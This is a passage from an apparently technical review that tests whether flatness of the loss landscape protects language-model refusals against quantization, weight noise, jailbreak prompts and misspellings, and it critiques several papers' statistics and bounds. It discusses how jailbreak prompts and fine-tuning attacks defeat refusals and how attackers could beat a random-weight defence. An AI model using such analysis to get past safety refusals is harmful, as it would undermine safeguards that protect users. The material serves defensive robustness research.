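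No test that only perturbs weights could have predicted this collapse, because the weights had 4 bits in both cases. Activation noise did not predict it either, since 15 percent noise raised perplexity only to 10.5. This is probably because a few activations are far larger than the rest. If one value is 100 and the others are close to 1, a 16-value grid from −100 to 100 has a spacing of about 13, and almost all the smaller values round to the same grid point. Noise in proportion to the normal variation does not erase the differences between smaller values like this.

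### Training without exact gradients

Liu and colleagues tried to make refusals more robust in two stages. The first was 100 steps of ordinary safety training. The second was ten steps of zeroth-order training, which estimates the gradient from the loss at pairs of perturbed weights:

$$\hat g=\frac{L(w+\beta v)-L(w-\beta v)}{2\beta}\,v$$

Here $v$ is a random normal vector and $\beta$ sets the size of the perturbation. If the loss is higher at $w+\beta v$ than at $w-\beta v$, the update moves the weights in the direction of $-v$. On average, the update follows the gradient of the loss smoothed by random noise, and the Gaussian-augmented optimizer minimizes this same smoothed loss. Liu and colleagues prove that one small enough step from a point with zero gradient reduces average-case sharpness, but they do not prove by how much.

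Ordinary safety training produced most of the improvement, lowering Llama's attack success rate with 4-bit weights from 21.0 to 9.0 percent by the HarmBench classifier. Liu and colleagues then applied the ten extra steps either to all layers or to a few. Their own method selects the layers where noise and quantization most increase the loss on safety data. They compared it with SNIP and WANDA, two methods for deciding which weights to prune.

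| Llama-3-8B-Instruct after safety training | Unchanged (%) | 4-bit weights (%) | Weight noise, level 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra steps | 6.7 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| Extra steps, all layers | 6.7 | 6.7 | 12.0 |
| Extra steps, layers sensitive to noise and quantization | 7.0 | 9.0 | 10.7 |
| Extra steps, SNIP layers | 7.0 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| Extra steps, WANDA layers | 7.0 | 13.7 | 10.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the extra steps improve robustness and that their choice of layers works best. Chance effects of rounding explain the pattern at least as well. The four models with extra steps had almost the same attack success rate before quantization, but with 4-bit weights their rates ranged from 6.7 to 13.7 percent. Under weight noise, the choice of layers made no difference. Rounding can produce such differences because a tiny change that carries a weight across the midpoint between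 two grid values shifts its rounded value by a full grid step. Noise does not magnify small changes in this way.

The ten extra steps may have been too few to flatten the landscape. With eight random directions per step, they sampled only 80 directions in a space of 8 billion dimensions. Applying the steps to all layers did not change the attack success rate under level 2 noise on any of the three measures, although the method is designed to improve resistance to noise. The drop from 12.0 to 10.7 percent in the other three models was the same for every choice of layers, so it probably has another cause, such as the 16-bit format in which Liu and colleagues saved those models. Repeating the ten steps with several random seeds and quantizing each result would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

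Noise tests may be more useful for comparing models that differ more. Watts and colleagues found that pretraining methods that reduce sharpness made models more robust to weight noise and quantization. A developer choosing between such methods could use noise as a first check, but would still need to quantize the finished model and test its refusals.

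## Whether flatness in the weights protects against changed inputs

Misspelling a word or disguising a dangerous request changes a model's input, not its weights. Flatness could still matter, because some input changes have the same effect on a network as a change to its weights. Researchers have used this equivalence to argue that a model with a wide basin is harder to fool. The equivalence is exact in a network's first layer, but the protection it guarantees is tiny and covers few of the changes attackers make.

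### Matching an input change with a weight change

A linear first layer multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $W$. If the input changes by $\delta_x$, the layer's output changes by $W\delta_x$. A weight change $\delta_W$ has the same effect on the original input if $\delta_Wx=W\delta_x$. The smallest such change, and its length, are

$$\delta_W=\frac{W\delta_x\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2},\qquad \|\delta_W\|=\frac{\|W\delta_x\|}{\|x\|}$$

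The later layers receive the same numbers in both cases, so the final answer is the same. A model that tolerates every change of length $\rho$ in its first-layer weights therefore tolerates every input change for which $\|W\delta_x\|\le\rho\|x\|$.

Suppose a model has only two weights, $w=(2,-1)$, and its margin in favour of refusing is $w\cdot x$. For the input $x=(3,4)$, the margin is 2. Changing the input by $(-0.4,\,0.2)$, a distance of 0.45, lowers the margin to 1. Changing the weights instead by $(-0.12,\,-0.16)$, a distance of 0.2, also lowers it to 1. To bring the margin to zero, either the weights must move at least 0.4 or the input must move at least 0.89.

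If both weights double, the margin becomes 4 and the weights must move 0.8 to change the answer, but the input still has to move only 0.89. The model looks twice as robust in a weight-perturbation test, although it still gives the same answer to every input. Relative distances avoid this problem. Both before and after the doubling, the answer changes when either the weight vector or the input moves by 18 percent of its own length.

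The matching weight change is specific to one input, whereas sharpness is usually an average over many examples. If a weight change raises the loss on one of 1,000 examples by 5 without affecting the others, the average rises by only 0.005. The loss can therefore look flat over a group of examples that includes easily disturbed inputs. Random noise in the weights would also almost always miss the matching direction.

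### Swapping tokens

A language model looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which has one column of numbers per token. Replacing token A with token B throughout a prompt has the same effect as overwriting A's column with B's, so the length of the matching weight change is the distance between the two embeddings. Chen, Dong and colleagues put this distance into their smoothing theorem. If the smoothed score is $p$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, then after replacing $k$ different tokens $e_i$ with $e_i'$ it is at least

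$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|We_i-We_i'\|^2}\right)$$

With a safety detector as the score, a value above 0.5 would certify that the answer stays safe on average over the noise.

With the earlier values of $\sigma=0.003$ and $p=0.9$, the bound again falls to 0.5 at a combined distance of 0.0038. An embedding in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers. If each has a typical size of 0.02, as assumed earlier for weights in general, two unrelated embeddings are about 1.7 apart, more than 400 times that distance. The noise has to be added only to the embedding matrix, where the model might tolerate more. But even noise as large as the embedding values, $\sigma=0.02$, would raise the distance only to 0.026.

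Chen, Dong and colleagues point out that some pairs of tokens have very similar embeddings, such as a word with and without a space before it, but acknowledge that only a small fraction of substitutions have negligible effects. They call the analysis heuristic because it considers only the first layer and relies on local flatness among the embeddings. It also requires the text to be split into tokens in a fairly stable way, so the bound does not cover attacks that greatly change the number of tokens or use random capital letters to make words split differently. Nor does the bound apply when an attacker replaces a word in one place and keeps it in another, because overwriting a column affects every occurrence of the token.

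They still conclude from basin width that larger models resist attack prompts better. The basin of Qwen2.5-32B was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-weight version. By their bound, doubling $\sigma$ would increase the permitted distance from 0.0038 to 0.0077, still far less than the distance between most tokens.

Chen, Dong and colleagues also apply the equivalence in the other direction, from weight changes to input changes. The embedding matrix can produce any vector, so for every damaging change to the embedding weights there is an input change that does the same damage. They argue that this explains why language models are vulnerable to both fine-tuning attacks and attack prompts. However, the matching input is usually a mixture of fractions of many tokens, which can't be typed as a prompt. The argument does not show that any real prompt comes close to it.

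### Why the guarantee is local

Earlier evidence for a link came from adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to fool it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that flatter minima were associated with better robustness on new images. They measured the flatness of the loss on altered images, so their measure of flatness already included the input changes.

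Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, derived a guarantee from flatness on the original inputs. They apply the equivalence to the last layer, with weights $w$, and treat the rest of the network as a function $\phi$ that turns an input into features. Their measure, relative sharpness, is

$$\kappa=\|w\|^2\operatorname{tr}(H)=\|w\|^2\,\|\phi(x)\|^2\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

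where $H$ is the Hessian for the last layer and $p_j$ is the probability the model assigns to class $j$. Like adaptive sharpness, $\kappa$ stays the same if $w$ doubles while the features halve, but it falls toward zero when the model becomes overconfident.

Depth weakens the argument because earlier layers can turn a small input change into a large change in the features. Suppose the features change by at most $L$ times the distance the input moves, and their length is at least $r$. An input change of length $\delta$ then corresponds to a relative change of at most $L\delta/r$ in the last layer. A Taylor expansion gives

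$$\text{rise in loss}\ \le\ \frac{L^2\kappa}{2r^2}\,\delta^2+\frac{kmL^6}{24r^3}\,\delta^3$$

for $k$ classes and $m$ features. The cubic term allows for the curvature itself to change as the input moves, and it doesn't depend on $\kappa$. Even a perfectly flat model is therefore guaranteed to keep the rise below $\epsilon$ only within

$$\delta=\frac{r}{L^2}\left(\frac{24\,\epsilon}{km}\right)^{1/3}$$

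With 10 classes, 512 features, $r=1$, $L=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this radius is about 0.0008, and doubling $L$ cuts it to a quarter. For a language model with 152,000 tokens to choose from and 3,584 features, it would be 47 times smaller at the same $L$ and $r$. (When $\kappa$ is large, the inequality gives a radius of about $(r/L)\sqrt{2\epsilon/\kappa}$. The informal version in the paper has a cube root instead and an extra term that grows with $L$, neither of which follows from the inequality.)

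The bound also leaves out the slope because it assumes the gradient is zero. With the usual classification loss, the gradient for a single example is never exactly zero. For example, if a two-class model gives the right answer a probability of 0.999 and $\|w\|\,\|\phi(x)\|=10$, a 1 percent change in the features can raise the loss by up to about 0.00014 through the slope but only 0.00001 through the curvature.

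Walter and colleagues conclude that flatness implies local but not global robustness, and they do not present the bound as tight. They also argue that the last layer determines the curvature of all the earlier layers, which would justify measuring only the last one. They note that this does not hold for transformers, because attention can add curvature.

### Flat regions where the model is wrong

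As with other Hessian measures, confidence lowers $\kappa$ even when the model is wrong. The table shows this for two possible answers and a margin in favour of the right one:

| Margin | Probability of the right answer (%) | $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$ | Slope of the loss per unit of margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.8 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −6 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.998 |

An attack that moves the margin from 6 to −6 passes through a region of high curvature and ends in a region as flat as the one where it started. Walter and colleagues observed this pattern in image classifiers. As an attack altered an image step by step, relative sharpness peaked and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising. They call the flat region where the model is confidently wrong the uncanny valley.

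They write that gradients nearly vanish there, which is true of the loss on the model's own wrong answer. But the loss on the right answer is at its steepest, as the last column shows. Worst-case sharpness, which includes the slope, would be high at such a point even though the trace of the Hessian is close to zero.

Curvature is also a poor way to compare the robustness of different models. Walter and colleagues trained one network normally and another adversarially. The adversarially trained network kept its answers over a radius about 20 times as large, but its trace was also higher, at 1.0 compared with 0.6. They attribute the higher trace to that network's lower confidence.

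In another experiment, the weights in the last layer of an image classifier were multiplied by 100, which changes the flatness but not the classifier's answers. A standard attack that had reduced accuracy to 0 percent now left it at 93 percent. But all the altered images that had fooled the original network also fooled the rescaled one. Rescaling turns a margin of 6 into 600, so the network assigns a wrong answer a probability of about $e^{-600}$. A computer normally rounds that to zero, which leaves the attack with no gradient to follow to the remaining errors.

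An earlier version of the work, *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024), included three language models with 7 billion weights. During an automated search for prompts that would make Vicuna comply with dangerous requests, average sharpness rose and then slowly fell. The pattern was weaker in Guanaco, and Llama 2 stayed in fairly sharp regions. Walter and colleagues suggest that attacks on language models are weak because the inputs are discrete, and they expect stronger attacks to reach flatter regions. Sharpness may also remain high because most text has several acceptable next tokens, so a model rarely puts nearly all its probability on one of them and the sum in the table stays well above zero.

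Chen, Dong and colleagues accept that flatness protects only locally, but reply that this is enough for fine-tuning because it moves a large model's weights only a short distance, whereas an attacker can search widely among inputs for a failure. They add that as models grow, basins widen and fine-tuning needs to move the weights less. They also regard flatness as worth preserving where the model is confident and right.

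The reply supports their claims about fine-tuning but not their claims about attack prompts. Even if fine-tuning moves the weights only a short distance, that may still be farther than the guarantee covers, since their own adversarial run ended well beyond the guaranteed distance.

### Attack prompts and altered weights

Some attack prompts stop working when the model's weights change slightly, but this may not mean that a wide basin protects against them. Peng and colleagues took prompts already known to defeat the refusals of Llama 2 or Vicuna and tried them on versions of each model with randomly altered weights. Some of the altered models refused far more often than the original.

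The Llama 2 result comes from six prompts, only four of which worked on the unaltered model in the test. Each prompt accounts for 17 percentage points of the attack success rate, and four successes out of six are compatible with a true rate from about 22 to 96 percent. The prompts were also selected because they had worked on the original weights, so changing the weights could easily make them fail but could do little to raise their success rate.

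A simple model shows why these prompts may be fragile. Suppose an attacker stops searching as soon as the refusal margin drops to −0.5, and random weight changes add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the margin. The noise restores the refusal 31 percent of the time, whereas an undisguised dangerous request with a margin of 6 would lose its refusal only about once in a billion draws. The difference comes from where the attacker stopped, since an attack that pushed the margin to −6 would survive the noise as reliably as the ordinary refusal does.

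Peng and colleagues mention a naive defence that randomly alters the weights before each answer. In their example, the attack would still work 69 percent of the time, and an attacker with five tries, each with fresh noise, would succeed at least once 99.7 percent of the time. They acknowledge that attackers could also design prompts to work on the original model and several altered ones at once. A test of whether the altered models are more robust would have to search for new prompts against them rather than reuse prompts made for other weights.

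### Misspelled questions and a landscape picture

Ordinary users change inputs too, by mistyping or rewording their questions. In *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) supported a claim about such changes with an early landscape picture. They compared three related models, each with 7 billion weights: Llama, which is only pretrained; Alpaca, which is Llama fine-tuned on instructions; and Beaver, which was trained further on human preferences. They altered 10, 20 or 33 percent of each of 1,000 open questions by misspelling words, swapping words or substituting synonyms. A reward model, trained to judge answers, scored the responses for helpfulness.

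| Model | Score on unaltered questions | Average drop (%) | Score with the most misspelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 22.6 | 7.81 | 15.7 |
| Alpaca | 37.2 | 7.80 | 27.7 |
| Beaver | 43.2 | 10.98 | 28.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes models less robust. But Llama and Alpaca had nearly the same percentage drop, so only the last stage of training, which produced Beaver, supports this conclusion. Beaver still gave the best answers when the questions were badly misspelled.

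The percentages depend on the reward scale's zero point, which is arbitrary. The average drops are about 1.8, 2.9 and 4.7 points. If the zero were 15 points higher, the same drops would be 23, 13 and 17 percent, and Llama would look the least robust. For harmfulness, the Llama 2 family showed the opposite of the trend reported for helpfulness. Altered questions worsened the pretrained 7-billion-weight model's harm score by an average of 6.20 percent, but the chat version's by only 0.34 percent.

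To support their conclusion, Wang and colleagues plotted the loss landscapes of Llama, Alpaca and Beaver. They write that Llama has "considerably lower flatness" than Alpaca, and Alpaca lower flatness than Beaver. This would make Beaver the flattest, although they consider it the least robust. They probably meant lower sharpness. Even with that correction, the plots would show a clear difference between Llama and Alpaca, although the word changes affected both models equally in percentage terms.

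The main text does not explain how the weights were changed. Even if it did, three models would be too few to establish a link between flatness in the loss landscape and robustness to changed words. If the two were unrelated, ranking three models by each would still produce the same order one time in six.

A better test would compare many requests to one model. For each request, researchers could measure separately how much weight noise and how many misspellings it takes to change the answer. As in a comparison of data groups, the requests would need similar starting margins, or the two measurements would probably correlate even if flatness gave no protection of its own.
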